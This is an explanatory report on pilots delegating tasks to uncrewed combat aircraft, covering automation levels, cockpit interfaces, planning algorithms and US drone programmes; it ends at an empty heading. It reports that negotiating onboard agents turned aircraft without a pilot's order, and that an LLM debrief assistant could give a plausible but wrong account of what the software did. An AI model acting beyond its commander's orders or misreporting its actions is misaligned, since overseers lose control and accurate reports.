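# How Pilots Delegate Tasks to Uncrewed Aircraft: Workload, Accuracy and Preference

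## What does it mean for a pilot to delegate a task to an uncrewed aircraft?

In manned-unmanned teaming (MUM-T), crewed and uncrewed vehicles work together on one mission, and the people in the crewed vehicle command the uncrewed ones. In an air force, this usually means that a fighter pilot directs several uncrewed aircraft while flying a jet. The pilot directs them by delegation, giving a task to an aircraft, which works out the steps and performs them under the pilot's authority.

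In *Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation* (Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte, 2021), eight experienced German Air Force pilots flew missions with uncrewed aircraft in a fast-jet simulator at the Bundeswehr University in Munich. In one mission, a crewed fighter and three uncrewed combat aircraft had to find a high-value target, strike it, and check whether the weapon had hit. On the way in, an unexpected enemy missile site (a pop-up threat) could appear, and the pilot then had to rework the plan in the air. A pilot can get such a target found, struck and checked in several ways, which differ in how much of the thinking the pilot still has to do.

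### From remote piloting to swarms

A pilot could fly the uncrewed aircraft by remote control, steering one to the target area and pointing its sensor, then steering another into a firing position. This involves no delegation, because each aircraft does nothing beyond the last control input it received. Remote piloting needs a fast, clean data link and somebody's full attention, which a fighter pilot in defended airspace can hardly spare for one extra aircraft, let alone three.

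Delegation starts when the pilot gives an aircraft a vehicle task, which is a job for exactly one aircraft. The mission above would need at least three vehicle tasks: reconnaissance, attack and hit assessment. Each order has to contain everything the aircraft needs to carry on alone. Heilemann and colleagues list this as the place, the action, the timing, the constraints (such as a required sensor or another task that must finish first) and the tactics, such as whether to do the job quickly or economically. Software in the aircraft, called the onboard agent, then plans the route, flies it and performs the task. Most of the coordination stays with the pilot, including making sure that the attacking aircraft doesn't arrive before the searching aircraft has found a target, and that the hit assessment follows the attack.

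When pilots delegate a team task, they also hand over the coordination. The pilot gives an order such as "deal with this target", and software splits it into vehicle tasks and assigns them to suitable aircraft. In an earlier design from the same institute, the onboard agents negotiated this split among themselves. Heilemann and colleagues report that in simulator trials of that design, which Gangl and colleagues published in 2013, the high level of autonomy and the complicated teamwork between machines reduced the pilots' understanding and control of the situation and encouraged complacency. The newer design puts a planning agent, software that assigns and schedules the tasks, in the cockpit with the pilot. The pilot can give it a whole team task or a single vehicle task, and can take a task back and assign it differently.

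That last option matters because a technically correct plan can still differ from what the pilot meant. The planning agent minimizes mission time and resource use, but an experienced pilot may want, for instance, to keep the crewed fighter away from a job the software has assigned to it. Heilemann and colleagues expected such mismatches, and so the need for corrections, mostly with team tasks, which save the pilot the most effort because one order settles the work of several aircraft at once.

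Unlike the members of a team, which have roles and a plan, the members of a swarm follow simple local rules, adjusting direction and speed in response to their neighbours. A swarm has perhaps more than ten fairly simple aircraft, and its overall behaviour emerges from these reactions. A pilot cannot usefully intervene in them. Heilemann and colleagues cite 2011 work by Coppin and Legras in which swarm performance dropped sharply or collapsed once people could intervene directly in the swarm's algorithms. They propose a swarm avatar, software that presents the whole swarm to the pilot as a single team member and translates an order, such as searching an area for vehicles, into settings for the swarm's rules. A pilot can inspect and change a team's plan aircraft by aircraft, but can give orders to a swarm only as a whole. Industry often uses "team" and "swarm" interchangeably, which obscures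 this difference.

In all of these forms, the handover is the moment when a task passes from the pilot to the uncrewed aircraft. In a transfer of control, by contrast, command of the aircraft itself passes from one human controller to another. The US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps want their operators to be able to transfer control of uncrewed aircraft to one another during a mission, according to *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026).

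### Supervisory control and levels of automation

Thomas Sheridan called this kind of relationship supervisory control, in which a person sets the goal, a machine controls the moment-to-moment operation, and the person watches and steps in when needed. In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank, writing about remotely operated undersea vehicles, set out a scale of ten levels of automation, based on how much of a job the machine does. At the lowest level, the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer proposes an action and waits for approval, and one level higher it acts unless the person vetoes the action in time. At the highest level, the computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

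Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the idea in 2000. They divided a job into four parts: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and doing it. A designer can automate each part to a different degree. In the mission above, an uncrewed aircraft might search for the target without help, propose an identification of what it finds, wait for the pilot to decide whether to fire, and then carry out the attack run fully automatically. A single autonomy rating for that aircraft would not show that the pilot makes the decision to fire, which is the part most people care about.

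The word "autonomous" is used just as loosely. In the research survey *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) reserve "autonomy" for systems that determine their own actions and operate without human intervention, and use "automation" for systems that depend on outside control. By these definitions, an aircraft that waits for a pilot to give it a task falls somewhere between the two, however capably it performs the task.

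Most human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, advise against automating as much as the technology allows. High levels of automation can leave users less aware of what is happening, make them complacent and let their skills fade, and Heilemann and colleagues treat this as common ground in the field. Too little automation overloads a pilot who has three extra aircraft to run. Delegation is an attempt to avoid both problems by letting the pilot decide, task by task, how much to hand over. Only experiments can show whether pilots choose well under pressure.

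### Why put the pilot in command?

A crew on the ground could also give these orders, as crews of armed drones have done for many years. But Heilemann and colleagues argue that jamming is a normal part of warfare, so nobody can count on a permanent connection to a distant command station. A fighter that flies near its uncrewed aircraft needs only a short link. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’* quotes Major General Joseph Kunkel, the US Air Force's director of force design, making the same case in January 2025: with a person in an aircraft alongside, "the chances of it getting cut off are less, we think". His hedge seems right, because a short link is harder to jam but can still be jammed, and an aircraft on a reconnaissance task may be a long way ahead of the fighter.

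The other reason, according to Heilemann and colleagues, is that ethical guidelines rule out fully autonomous operation in combat and call for a human decision-maker on site. Kunkel said that fully autonomous drones would "not be compliant with the American way of war".

However, a pilot who is close to a decision may not have time to make it. A ground crew only has to run its aircraft, whereas a fighter pilot also has a jet to fly and may be under attack. The Munich simulator's designers deliberately reduced this competition for the pilot's time by automating most of the radar work and much of the flying. They reasoned that future fighters will do the same and that the F-35 is already moving in that direction. They assumed that piloting would then take very little effort, so running the uncrewed aircraft would be about as complex as it is at a ground station in most situations. If future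 cockpits are busier than that, the simulator's results will look too good.

### What the experiments measure

Studies of delegation mostly compare workload, accuracy and preference. Workload is the mental effort that tasks demand. Researchers often ask pilots to rate it after each run using the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire with separate scales for mental demand, time pressure, frustration and other factors. Accuracy covers errors, such as assigning a task to an aircraft that lacks the right sensor or planning a sequence of tasks that cannot work, and how long pilots take to notice and fix them. Preference covers what pilots say they would rather use and what they pick when they have a choice.

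Workload, accuracy and preference may not improve together. A pilot can prefer the slower of two methods because it gives them more control. Low workload can be a good sign, but it can also mean that the pilot has stopped checking what the aircraft is doing.

For that reason many researchers also look at situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A pilot with good situation awareness knows that the attacking aircraft is two minutes from the target, realises that the search will not be over by then, and foresees that the aircraft will be circling within range of a missile site. A pilot who knows only the first of these facts has read the display correctly but has not recognised the danger to the aircraft.

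Pilots have to trust the machine to some extent because they cannot check everything. Trust calibration means matching that trust to how reliable the machine is. A pilot who trusts too little redoes the planning agent's work and gains nothing from delegating. Too much trust can lead to automation bias, the habit of following a machine's advice without checking it enough. Defense News (2026) reported that Frank Kendall, a former Secretary of the Air Force, told a roundtable in July 2026 that "you have to accumulate a basis for trust over time" and recommended simulators with pilots in the loop because they allow far more trials than flying does. This advice is sensible, but a simulator can calibrate trust only if the simulated aircraft fails in the ways the real one will.

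### Where the aircraft stand in late 2026

The largest programme that depends on this kind of delegation is the US effort to build collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that fly under the direction of fighter pilots. In June 2026 the Air Force ordered two designs into production, the FQ-42 Vengeance from General Atomics and the FQ-44 Fury from Anduril. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* calls them semi-autonomous and gives a goal of more than 150 by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. In September, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink announced a faster plan, with at least 500 in service by 2032 (DefenseScoop, *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032*, 2026). None is in operational service yet, and Trevithick puts the first entry into service around the end of the decade.

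Meink expects the aircraft to fly "many of the same missions that we do with manned fighters today". Kendall described a narrower role for the first batch. According to Defense News, he called these aircraft "all the same" as weapons carriers and said sensors and perhaps electronic warfare equipment would follow in the second batch. If he is right, the early CCAs suit the strike in the Munich mission better than the search before it or the check afterwards, and a pilot will have fewer kinds of task to delegate than in the simulator.

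The software that will turn a pilot's orders into a CCA's actions is less settled than the airframes, so nobody can yet test pilots on the final version. The Air Force buys it separately, under the name mission autonomy, from a pool of six companies. It has funded three of them (Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) for the first of two six-month competitive phases, and will evaluate their progress before making awards for the second. It plans to pick a main supplier for the first batch by summer 2027.

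F-22 pilots are to be the first to command CCAs from the air, followed by pilots of the F-35 and the future F-47. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that an F-22 pilot gave high-level directives to an FQ-44 in flight in October 2026. Because the directives were high-level, this was delegation rather than remote piloting.

How many CCAs each pilot will command is unclear, and the proposals have tended to grow. In March 2023 Kendall planned on two for each of 500 fighters, according to Janes. By September 2024 his starting range was three to five, and he was talking of "bigger numbers than that now". A paper from the Mitchell Institute, an aerospace think tank, had already recommended six or seven in late 2022. In January 2025 Jim Taiclet, the chief executive of Lockheed Martin, said that an F-35 could already control eight. On the same day,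 according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Kunkel said that the workable ratio of CCAs to pilots was higher than the Air Force had expected, and with simpler software, but that the exact figure was classified. In a December 2026 article about Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey's warning that pilots could be overwhelmed by data, Trevithick gives the range as three to eight.

Taiclet's company builds the F-35, and his figure is for how many aircraft can be controlled from the jet, not how many a pilot can keep track of in a fight. That second number depends heavily on the form of delegation. A pilot who gives eight aircraft separate vehicle tasks has to fit eight schedules together, but might need only a single order and some checking if all eight share one team task. The Munich group has built its applications around teams of three to five uncrewed aircraft per command vehicle, so its experience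 covers only the lower half of the range now under discussion.

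## How does a pilot hand over a task from the cockpit?

In the Munich fighter simulator, the pilot flies the crewed jet with a stick and throttle and gives orders to the uncrewed aircraft on a large display in the middle of the instrument panel. Suppose three uncrewed aircraft are flying to a target when an enemy missile site appears near the route, and the pilot wants one of them to destroy it.

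### The steps of a handover

The pilot begins by selecting the missile site on the display. Every task in this design starts from a place or an object. Heilemann and colleagues sort these into points (a building or a missile launcher), lines (a road or a river), areas (a zone to search) and moving points (a car or another aircraft). The type affects what the order has to contain. A single coordinate is enough for a building, while an area needs a boundary. The order should also reflect how accurately the pilot knows the location.

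A ring-shaped menu then lists only the actions that fit the selected object and its context. A fighter pilot has far too many possible tasks for one menu, so the software groups them into five contexts: navigation, operations against enemy air power, strikes on ground targets, suppression of air defences, and electronic warfare. In the same menu, the pilot chooses whether the task is for one aircraft, a team or a swarm.

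On the next page the pilot can set the task's timing, constraints and tactics, including its duration and priority. Entering all of this by hand would take too long with a missile site ahead, so the designers interviewed German fighter pilots and filled in some of the settings in advance. A pilot with a particular tactic in mind can change them. The defaults keep the order short, but they also let a hurried pilot send off an aircraft with settings that nobody has looked at during the mission.

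The pilot then assigns the task on a page that shows each aircraft's tasks along a timeline. The pilot can pick an aircraft or leave the choice to the planning agent. An aircraft that lacks the necessary sensor or weapon has no free slot on this page, so the pilot can't pick it by mistake.

Once the task is in the plan, the same timeline shows the revised plan, and the pilot can see the drawbacks of the new sequence. For example, destroying the missile site might delay the main strike by several minutes. The Munich procedure ends here. Other designs could make the pilot press a separate button to send the command to the aircraft. This extra step would catch accidental inputs, but a distracted pilot could forget it and leave the aircraft waiting for a command the pilot thinks they have already sent.

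The onboard agent now flies the aircraft to the missile site and carries out the attack while the pilot watches. To correct the plan, the pilot repeats the actions of the original order, selecting the task and giving it to another aircraft or moving it to another time. If the software has a wrong or missing rule about how two tasks depend on each other, the pilot has to enter the correct rule by hand. The planning agent can warn a pilot who breaks a rule and suggest a fix, but only if that rule is already in the software.

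Heilemann and colleagues acknowledge that this process may be too slow in the most urgent situations, and that the software may then have to help draw up the plan. One such situation is when a missile site is about to fire.

### Four levels of delegation

The Munich interface offers four levels of delegation for assigning a task. At every level, the pilot has already chosen the target and the action. The levels differ in who chooses the aircraft, the order of its tasks and the start time.

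| Level | What the pilot decides | What the software decides |
|---|---|---|
| Any team member | Only the task itself | The aircraft, the task's position in that aircraft's list, and the start time |
| A named aircraft | The aircraft | The position in the list and the start time |
| A position in the task list | The aircraft and the order of its tasks | The start time, and any changes to tasks that depend on this one |
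| A fixed start time | The aircraft and the exact start time | How to fit the other tasks around that time |

The pilot can assign a team task only at the "any team member" level, because the software has to divide the task among several aircraft. The pilot can give a swarm a task at any level.

For the missile site, a pilot would tap the button for the whole team if any aircraft could attack it, or name one aircraft to save another's weapons for the main target. Choosing a position in the list lets the pilot put the missile site before the main strike without calculating when either will happen. In the trials, the pilots used this level most for single-aircraft tasks.

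A fixed start time gives the pilot the most control but leaves the planning agent the least room to adjust the schedule. It makes sense when the attack has to coincide with something outside the plan, such as another formation crossing the area at an agreed time. But because the planning agent must treat the time as binding, it cannot delay the attack if an earlier task overruns, and the pilot may have to step in just when the plan is going wrong.

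### Why the pilot needs a timeline as well as a map

A map doesn't show the order of tasks that happen at the same spot, even though it is the obvious way to show a mission and pilots are used to maps. The strike on a target has to wait for the search, and the check afterwards has to wait for the strike, but on a map all three are symbols on top of one another.

Each aircraft has its own row on a timeline, and each task is a block whose length shows how long it takes. Suppose one aircraft finishes searching at minute 12, a second strikes at minute 13 and a third checks the result at minute 16. The pilot then inserts the attack on the missile site before the second aircraft's strike. The attack and the detour take six minutes, so the strike moves to minute 19 and the check to minute 22. The third aircraft has no new task and its route on the map looks the same, but it now has to arrive six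 minutes later, perhaps by circling somewhere safe. The pilot can see this delay on the timeline immediately.

The Munich planning agent makes such shifts by itself. It accounts for travel time between tasks, tasks that must finish before others can start, and tasks that several aircraft must perform at the same time. The pilot still has to judge whether the result is acceptable and needs the map to do so, because a timeline doesn't show that a supposedly safe place to circle is within range of another missile site.

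### Choosing between whole plans

The Munich pilot changes the plan one task at a time. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has designed a fighter display for software that instead proposes complete plans for all the aircraft. The pilot picks one and adapts it if necessary. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) compares this to a route planner such as Google Maps, which offers a few routes and lists the duration, distance and fuel efficiency of each. A mission plan has far more properties than a car journey, so a display that showed them all at once would be unreadable.

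To decide what to show, the designers worked with military pilots to arrange the properties in five levels of detail:

1. The expected success of the whole mission.
2. How well the plan meets the mission's objectives, and how risky it is.
3. What lies behind those two measures. For the objectives, these are the assignment of tasks, the timing and the use of resources. For the risk, they are the danger to the pilot's own jet, to the uncrewed aircraft under the pilot's command and to other friendly aircraft, and the chance of a mishap.
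4. Physical functions, such as flight performance and weapon performance.
5. Physical parts, such as the state of an engine or the hydraulics.

The screen always shows the top three levels as bars and small icons next to a large map. The pilot opens the lower levels only when needed. Clicking the timing icon, for instance, brings up a timeline of every task. An icon is light grey when all is well, yellow for a moderate deviation and red for a serious one, so a pilot who sees only grey can go back to flying.

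Ernst and colleagues illustrate the colours with a plan that has an expected success of 40%, a compliance with the objectives of 60% and a risk of 80%. The icons for task assignment and for danger to the uncrewed aircraft are red, and the one for resources is yellow. The designers write that the two second-level measures, compliance and risk, add up to the success rate, but they don't give a formula. One formula that fits is the average of the compliance (60) and 100 minus the risk (20).

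If the software does work this way, the 40% is a score and not the probability that the mission will succeed. Very different plans could get the same score. A plan that meets 90% of the objectives at 80% risk would score 55%, and so would a plan that meets 50% of them at 40% risk. A pilot who compared only the top line would have no reason to prefer either plan, although the riskier one might lose several aircraft.

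Their main example is a strike on an airfield by eight uncrewed aircraft. A surface-to-air missile system unexpectedly appears near the runway, and the current plan can no longer succeed. Its expected success drops, and the same two icons turn red because the aircraft are in more danger and some tasks no longer work. The software then proposes two new plans, A and B, and shows their bars and icons beside those of the current plan. The pilot can put both new plans on the map at once, A in blue and B in brown, to see which aircraft would attack which target. Two timelines below the map show when each task would happen under each plan.

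The pilot's judgement matters most when neither of two plans is better in every way. Ernst and colleagues describe a choice between a plan that is likely to achieve its tasks but may lose aircraft, and one that protects the aircraft but is less likely to achieve the tasks. Planning software can't make this choice without data on how important the target is, and that importance may have changed since take-off.

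Fighter pilots helped design the display, but none had evaluated it when Ernst and colleagues published their paper. Earlier simulator studies tested the same style of icons with airline pilots and drone pilots, who spotted abnormal system states accurately and found the displays clear. Those results support the colours, but noticing a red icon is much easier than choosing between two plans for eight aircraft while under attack. The side-by-side comparison, which is the new part of the design, still needs to be tested separately.

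### Tablet, built-in display, stick or voice

Both designs rely on the pilot being able to press the right part of a screen. In a real fighter, how reliably the pilot can do this depends on the device and on how the jet is moving.

The US Air Force has started with tablets. According to TWZ's *F-22 Raptors Will Be First To Control ‘Fighter Drone’ Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, the service's budget request for fiscal year 2026 included 142 tablets with cabling at about $86,000 each, roughly one for every combat-ready F-22. An F-22 pilot has used a tablet interface called Bashi to direct an MQ-20, an uncrewed jet that stands in for a CCA in tests. A tablet can carry orders at quite different levels of delegation. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* lists orders ranging from adjusting waypoints, which is close to remote piloting, to flying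 a combat air patrol and engaging an airborne threat.

Tablets are attractive mainly because they are quick to add. Developers quoted in TWZ's *How fighter jet pilots could stop worrying* said that giving a pilot a tablet was faster and easier than upgrading the software that runs a jet's avionics, especially during testing. That may explain why the US Navy pilots in Fletcher (2026), *Navy F-35 pilots train to wield drones with touchscreen tablets*, practised directing several drones from simulated F-35s with separate tablets, even though the F-35 already has a 20-by-8-inch touchscreen.

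The same developers conceded that pilots don't want another thing to look at in the cockpit. Michael Atwood, a vice president at General Atomics, flew with a tablet himself and said it was "really hard to fly the airplane", let alone operate its weapons, while also thinking about where the other aircraft was and what it would do when. The Aviationist's *Battle Manager-Pilot Commands AI-controlled Aircraft In Real Time During Skunk Works Test* (2024) describes a flight test that year in which a "battle manager" used a touchscreen to assign targets to two uncrewed jets. The battle manager sat in the back seat of a two-seat trainer, whereas an F-22 pilot has to fly the aircraft alone. John Clark, who then led Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works, said in 2024 that a touch-based interface might be the fastest way to begin experiments but "may not be the end state".

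Moving the same buttons to a built-in display would remove the extra screen, but the pilot would still have to hit them with a finger. In Hush-Kit's *What is good and bad about the F-35 cockpit* (2021), an anonymous F-35 pilot estimated that about 20% of presses in flight landed on the wrong part of the screen, usually because of turbulence or G, the force that builds up in a hard turn. The pilot missed the Harrier's physical keys, which let a pilot type coordinates by feel while looking out of the window. This is one person's estimate and concerns the jet's own systems, but a drone-control page on the same screen would have the same problem.

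General Cropsey, whose warning about data overload Trevithick reported, wants commanding CCAs to be as intuitive as using a phone: "You touch the thing, it comes on." The F-35 pilot found a cockpit touchscreen harder to use than a phone, because people hold a phone and type with their thumbs, while a pilot has to stab at a large screen with one finger and has nowhere to rest the hand.

Experiments support this complaint, though not for every task. *Turbulent touch* compared cockpit controls and found that touch was faster than a trackball for large targets at every level of simulated turbulence, but slower and less accurate for precise pointing, particularly in strong vibration. Coutts and Plant tested 26 people and found that errors and workload rose with turbulence. Both also depended on where the screen was, which matters if a tablet has to go wherever there is room. In *Future flight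 decks*, Avsar, Fischer and Rodden put weights on people's wrists to imitate 2 and 3 G and found a large effect on touchscreen use. However, fighters can pull about 9 G, and a weighted wrist reproduces only part of what the body goes through.

Larger touchscreen keys help pilots type faster, but only up to a point. In *Anti-Mistouch Design and Usability Evaluation of Aircraft Human-Machine Interaction Touch Interface* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), 15 pilots typed an 11-digit number in a moving simulator. They took 5.97 seconds with 14 mm keys, 4.97 with 18 mm keys and 5.54 with 24 mm keys. Another eight people then tried 18 mm keys that changed colour when pressed and ignored accidental double taps. Compared with plain 14 mm keys, these cut the average time by 12.5% and errors by 15.4%. The simulator reproduced only one level of vibration.

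These findings affect the choice of delegation level. Giving a task to the whole team takes one press on a large button, which a pilot can manage in rough air. Dragging a task to an exact place on a timeline requires precise pointing, which vibration makes harder. The Munich pilots were on the ground when they chose positions in the task list, with no added G-force on their arms. In a hard turn, they might leave more of the decision to the software because the large button is easier to press.

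Using a touchscreen may also matter less than how much time the pilot has. Xue, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Research on the Applicability of Touchscreens in Manned/Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Cooperative Missions*, had 30 students, none of them pilots, supervise two simulated drones while monitoring flight instruments and a radar picture. The touchscreen was more physically demanding than conventional controls, but made no significant overall difference to speed or error rate. Time limits of two to four seconds raised the error rate, and more than half of the errors under those limits were problems the students had failed to notice.

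Controls on the stick and throttle let a pilot give orders without letting go of either. Fighter pilots already use such controls for sensors and weapons, and the F-35 pilot recalled steering a Harrier's targeting pod with a thumb control on the throttle. Moving a cursor this way may, like using a trackball, make precise pointing easier in turbulence because the hand has something to rest on. But there is room for only a few switches, and most are already in use. They would suit short orders, such as accepting a proposed plan or cancelling an attack, much better than setting up a new task from scratch.

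Voice leaves a pilot's hands and eyes free, but the F-35 pilot who wrote for Hush-Kit found the jet's speech recognition too inconsistent under G to rely on and had never met anyone who used it. Levulis, DeLucia and Kim (2018), in *Effects of Touch, Voice, and Multimodal Input, and Task Load*, asked people in a helicopter simulation to supervise three drones and two helicopters while answering the radio. Those who could use only their voice did worse on every task than those who had a touchscreen, and reported a higher workload and poorer situation awareness.

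Speech recognition has improved a great deal since 2018 and 2021, so misheard words may be less of a problem today. But a pilot still cannot talk to a wingman over the radio and to an uncrewed aircraft at the same time. In the helicopter study, people who had both touch and voice also outperformed those with voice alone, which is a reason to offer voice alongside other controls rather than in place of them.

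## What does the automation do with a delegated task?

An order from the pilot specifies what should happen, where, and within which limits. Before any aircraft can act on a large order, software has to break it into jobs, choose an aircraft for each job and schedule the jobs. In the Munich fighter simulator, the planning agent does this, and the onboard agents then carry out the jobs and report back.

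### Breaking a large order into jobs

A vehicle task can go straight into the schedule because one aircraft does the whole job. A team task such as "deal with this target" must first be broken into smaller tasks. One established technique is the hierarchical task network, which Erol, Hendler and Nau analysed in 1994. Engineers classify tasks as primitive if an aircraft can carry them out directly and compound if it can't. For every compound task, they write one or more recipes that list the smaller tasks inside it, their order, and the circumstances in which the recipe applies. The software replaces each compound task with a suitable recipe and repeats this until only primitive tasks are left.

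For a building at a known location, the recipe might contain just a strike and a check of the result. For a missile launcher seen moving around a valley, it would begin with a search. If air defences protect the launcher, the strike might itself be a compound task whose recipe adds jamming at the same time. The same order from the pilot would then produce two jobs for the building and four for the launcher.

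Recipes make the software fairly predictable, since a pilot who knows them can guess what it will do with an order. Some designers build on this by naming recipes like the plays in a sports team's playbook. But the software cannot handle a situation for which nobody has written a recipe. Heilemann and colleagues mention logical planning as another way to split a team task. Engineers describe what each action requires and changes, and the software searches for a chain of actions that reaches the goal. It can find combinations that no engineer thought of, but these may also surprise the pilot.

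### Choosing the aircraft and the times

The planning agent now faces an optimisation problem: it has to find the best set of choices that breaks none of the rules. The choices, or variables, are which aircraft performs each task, where the task comes in that aircraft's list, and when it starts. The objective is the quantity that the software tries to make as small as possible. In the Munich planning agent, it combines mission time and the use of resources. The rules, or constraints, are roughly these:

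- Each vehicle task goes to exactly one aircraft, which must have the right sensor or weapon.
- An aircraft can't start a task until it has finished the previous one and flown to the new location.
- A task that depends on another can't start until the other has ended.
- Tasks that have to happen together must start together.
- If the pilot has fixed a start time, the software can't move it.

An objective that combines time and resources has to specify how many minutes saved would justify using one more missile. Whoever sets the weighting makes that tactical judgement before the mission, probably without knowing which target the pilot will face. *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms* (Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich, 2026), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes the same kind of problem, but its objective is to maximise the effectiveness of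 the mission. That is closer to what a commander wants, but software can't measure effectiveness directly, as it can time or fuel, so somebody still has to define it.

The number of possible plans grows quickly as aircraft and tasks are added. Three aircraft can divide up and order six tasks in 20,160 ways. Four aircraft can do the same with ten tasks in just over a billion ways, and an eleventh task multiplies that number by 14. The constraints rule out many of these plans, but a planner that has to answer within seconds can't rely on checking the rest one by one.

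Heilemann and colleagues list three widely used families of methods. Integer programming represents each choice as a whole number, for example one if an aircraft does a task and zero if it doesn't, and can then discard large groups of bad plans without checking each one. Markov decision processes suit tasks with uncertain results, such as a search that may find nothing, because they work out the best next action for every situation that could follow. Game theory treats the aircraft as players that each choose what is best for themselves, under rules meant to make those choices good for the team. The Munich group accepts a plan that is optimal or close to it, which suits a pilot who is approaching a missile site and can't wait another minute for a perfect plan.

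### Inserting a task into a plan

Suppose aircraft A is busy with task T1 until minute 7. It then flies for three minutes to T2, a strike that lasts from minute 10 to minute 12. Aircraft B has task T3, checking the result of the strike. T3 can't begin until T2 is over, so the planning agent has scheduled it for minute 12.

The pilot now orders an attack on a missile site and places it in A's list directly after T1. The attack takes three minutes. The site is two minutes' flight from T1 and four from T2.

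The planning agent works forward from the first change. A leaves T1 at minute 7, reaches the missile site at minute 9 and finishes there at minute 12. It then flies for four minutes and reaches T2 at minute 16. The strike still takes two minutes, so B can't start its check until minute 18.

| Task | Aircraft | Old plan | New plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | A | Until minute 7 | Until minute 7 |
| Attack on the missile site | A | None | Minutes 9 to 12 |
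| T2, the strike | A | Minutes 10 to 12 | Minutes 16 to 18 |
| T3, the check | B | From minute 12 | From minute 18 |

The three-minute attack delays the strike by six minutes because A also spends three more minutes flying than before. If the pilot had fixed T2 at minute 10, the planner could not have produced this plan. It would have had to find another aircraft for the missile site or alert the pilot that the two orders conflict.

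### Flying the task and reporting back

The onboard agent receives a task and a time, then works out the remaining details itself. Its route depends on the tactics settings, so a quick strike and an economical one can follow different flight paths. The planning agent and the pilot handle any changes to the team's plan.

The transit times in the example are estimates, so the planning agent can keep the schedule correct only if the aircraft report their progress. If headwinds lengthen A's last leg from four minutes to six, the strike ends at minute 20, and B needs that update before it is committed to arriving at minute 18. If jamming cuts off contact with A at minute 12, the cockpit timeline can show only where A should be. The pilot then has to decide whether to assume the strike took place and send B.

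American pilots will get some feedback of this kind from CCAs. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen commands the unit working out how the US Air Force should use them. At a February 2026 panel, transcribed in AFA's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), Jensen described a pilot sending a command from a tablet over a data link and then checking whether the aircraft was carrying it out. The check matters because an acknowledgement shows only that the aircraft received the order. The aircraft can still carry it out wrongly, for example by searching an area from the wrong side.

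The reasons for an aircraft's behaviour are harder to report than its position. Jensen says that in early demonstrations, software engineers went through code and results to find out what had happened, which he thought would never work in a pilots' debrief. He wants to ask a large language model what the software did and why instead. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Human-AI mission debrief enters Air Force through ARCADE* describes an AI assistant that the laboratory is integrating into the unit's debriefs.

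Such an assistant needs a good record of the flight. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter purchases, told the same panel that his team was still learning which commands and parts of the software's logic it could extract. Where the record has gaps, a language model may give a plausible but wrong reason. An explanation after landing also comes too late for a pilot who wants to know why an aircraft has just turned left.

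### Who coordinates the aircraft?

In the example, one planning agent worked out the new times for both aircraft. The Munich researchers and their colleagues arrived at this arrangement after trying others, which Heilemann and colleagues compare.

| Design | What the pilot provides | Who coordinates the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| An agent in each aircraft | A separate task for each aircraft | Mostly the pilot |
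| Agents that negotiate | One team task | The onboard agents, among themselves |
| Agents as the pilot's equals | A share of the work towards a common objective | The pilot and the agents together |
| A central planning agent | Team tasks or vehicle tasks | The planning agent, as far as the pilot lets it |

Uhrmann and Schulte described the design with separate tasks in 2012, and researchers have demonstrated it for ground control stations and helicopter missions. It is easy to understand because every aircraft does what the pilot told it to. But the pilot has to work out sums like the one above for every aircraft each time something changes.

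In the negotiating design, which Schulte and Meitinger described in 2010, agents aboard up to five aircraft bargained over the parts of a team task. Pilots had less understanding and control with this design in the 2013 simulator trials by Gangl and colleagues. Meitinger and Schulte's 2009 design had gone further. A pilot worked with four agents, each aboard its own aircraft, that pursued the mission objective on their own initiative, and pilots found the resulting behaviour hard to follow. Heilemann and colleagues don't report how many pilots took part in either experiment, so these results are better evidence that a problem exists than of how large it is.

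The problem could arise when a missile site appears and the agents negotiate a response. The nearest aircraft takes on the attack, another takes over its search area, and a third moves up to cover the gap. Within seconds, three aircraft turn without an order from the pilot. The reasons for the turns are spread across messages among several machines, so the pilot has no single plan to look at. It also isn't obvious which order would undo the change, because sending one aircraft back could start another negotiation. Agents that act as equals add to the uncertainty because they can start something without the pilot's order. If the aircraft's decisions are usually right, a pilot who can't follow them may stop trying, which would explain the complacency that the 2013 trials also found.

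With a central planning agent, there is one plan, and the pilot can inspect it and change any part. Heilemann and colleagues' planning agent can also offer help without being asked, but the pilot mostly gives it orders.

Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich come to a similar conclusion from a review of other work. They call any coordinated group of three or more uncrewed vehicles a swarm, so their comparison includes what the Munich group calls teams. They rate centralised control high for predictability and ease of human oversight, and decentralised control low for both. They think people can hardly understand or influence the combined behaviour of many independent agents in real time. They rate decentralised control higher for tolerating faults and coping with poor communications. Centralised control gets only a medium rating for these, assuming it has backup command nodes and a network in which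 messages can take several routes. They write in their abstract that centralised control is better on every measure, but their own ratings contradict this.

Those weak points matter in a fighter because the enemy can shoot it down or jam it. If the planning agent is in the pilot's jet, the uncrewed aircraft would then lose both their planner and their commander. They could finish their current tasks, but would need another jet or some authority of their own to start new ones.

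In hybrid designs, a central node makes the mission-level decisions and the vehicles handle low-level behaviour themselves. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich also judge these designs to be as hard for a person to oversee as fully decentralised ones. The Munich design is quite close to a hybrid, because its onboard agents plan their own routes, yet the eight pilots in the 2021 experiments rated its transparency highly. How much each aircraft does alone may matter less to pilots than whether they can see all the assignments in one place.

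### Giving a task to a swarm

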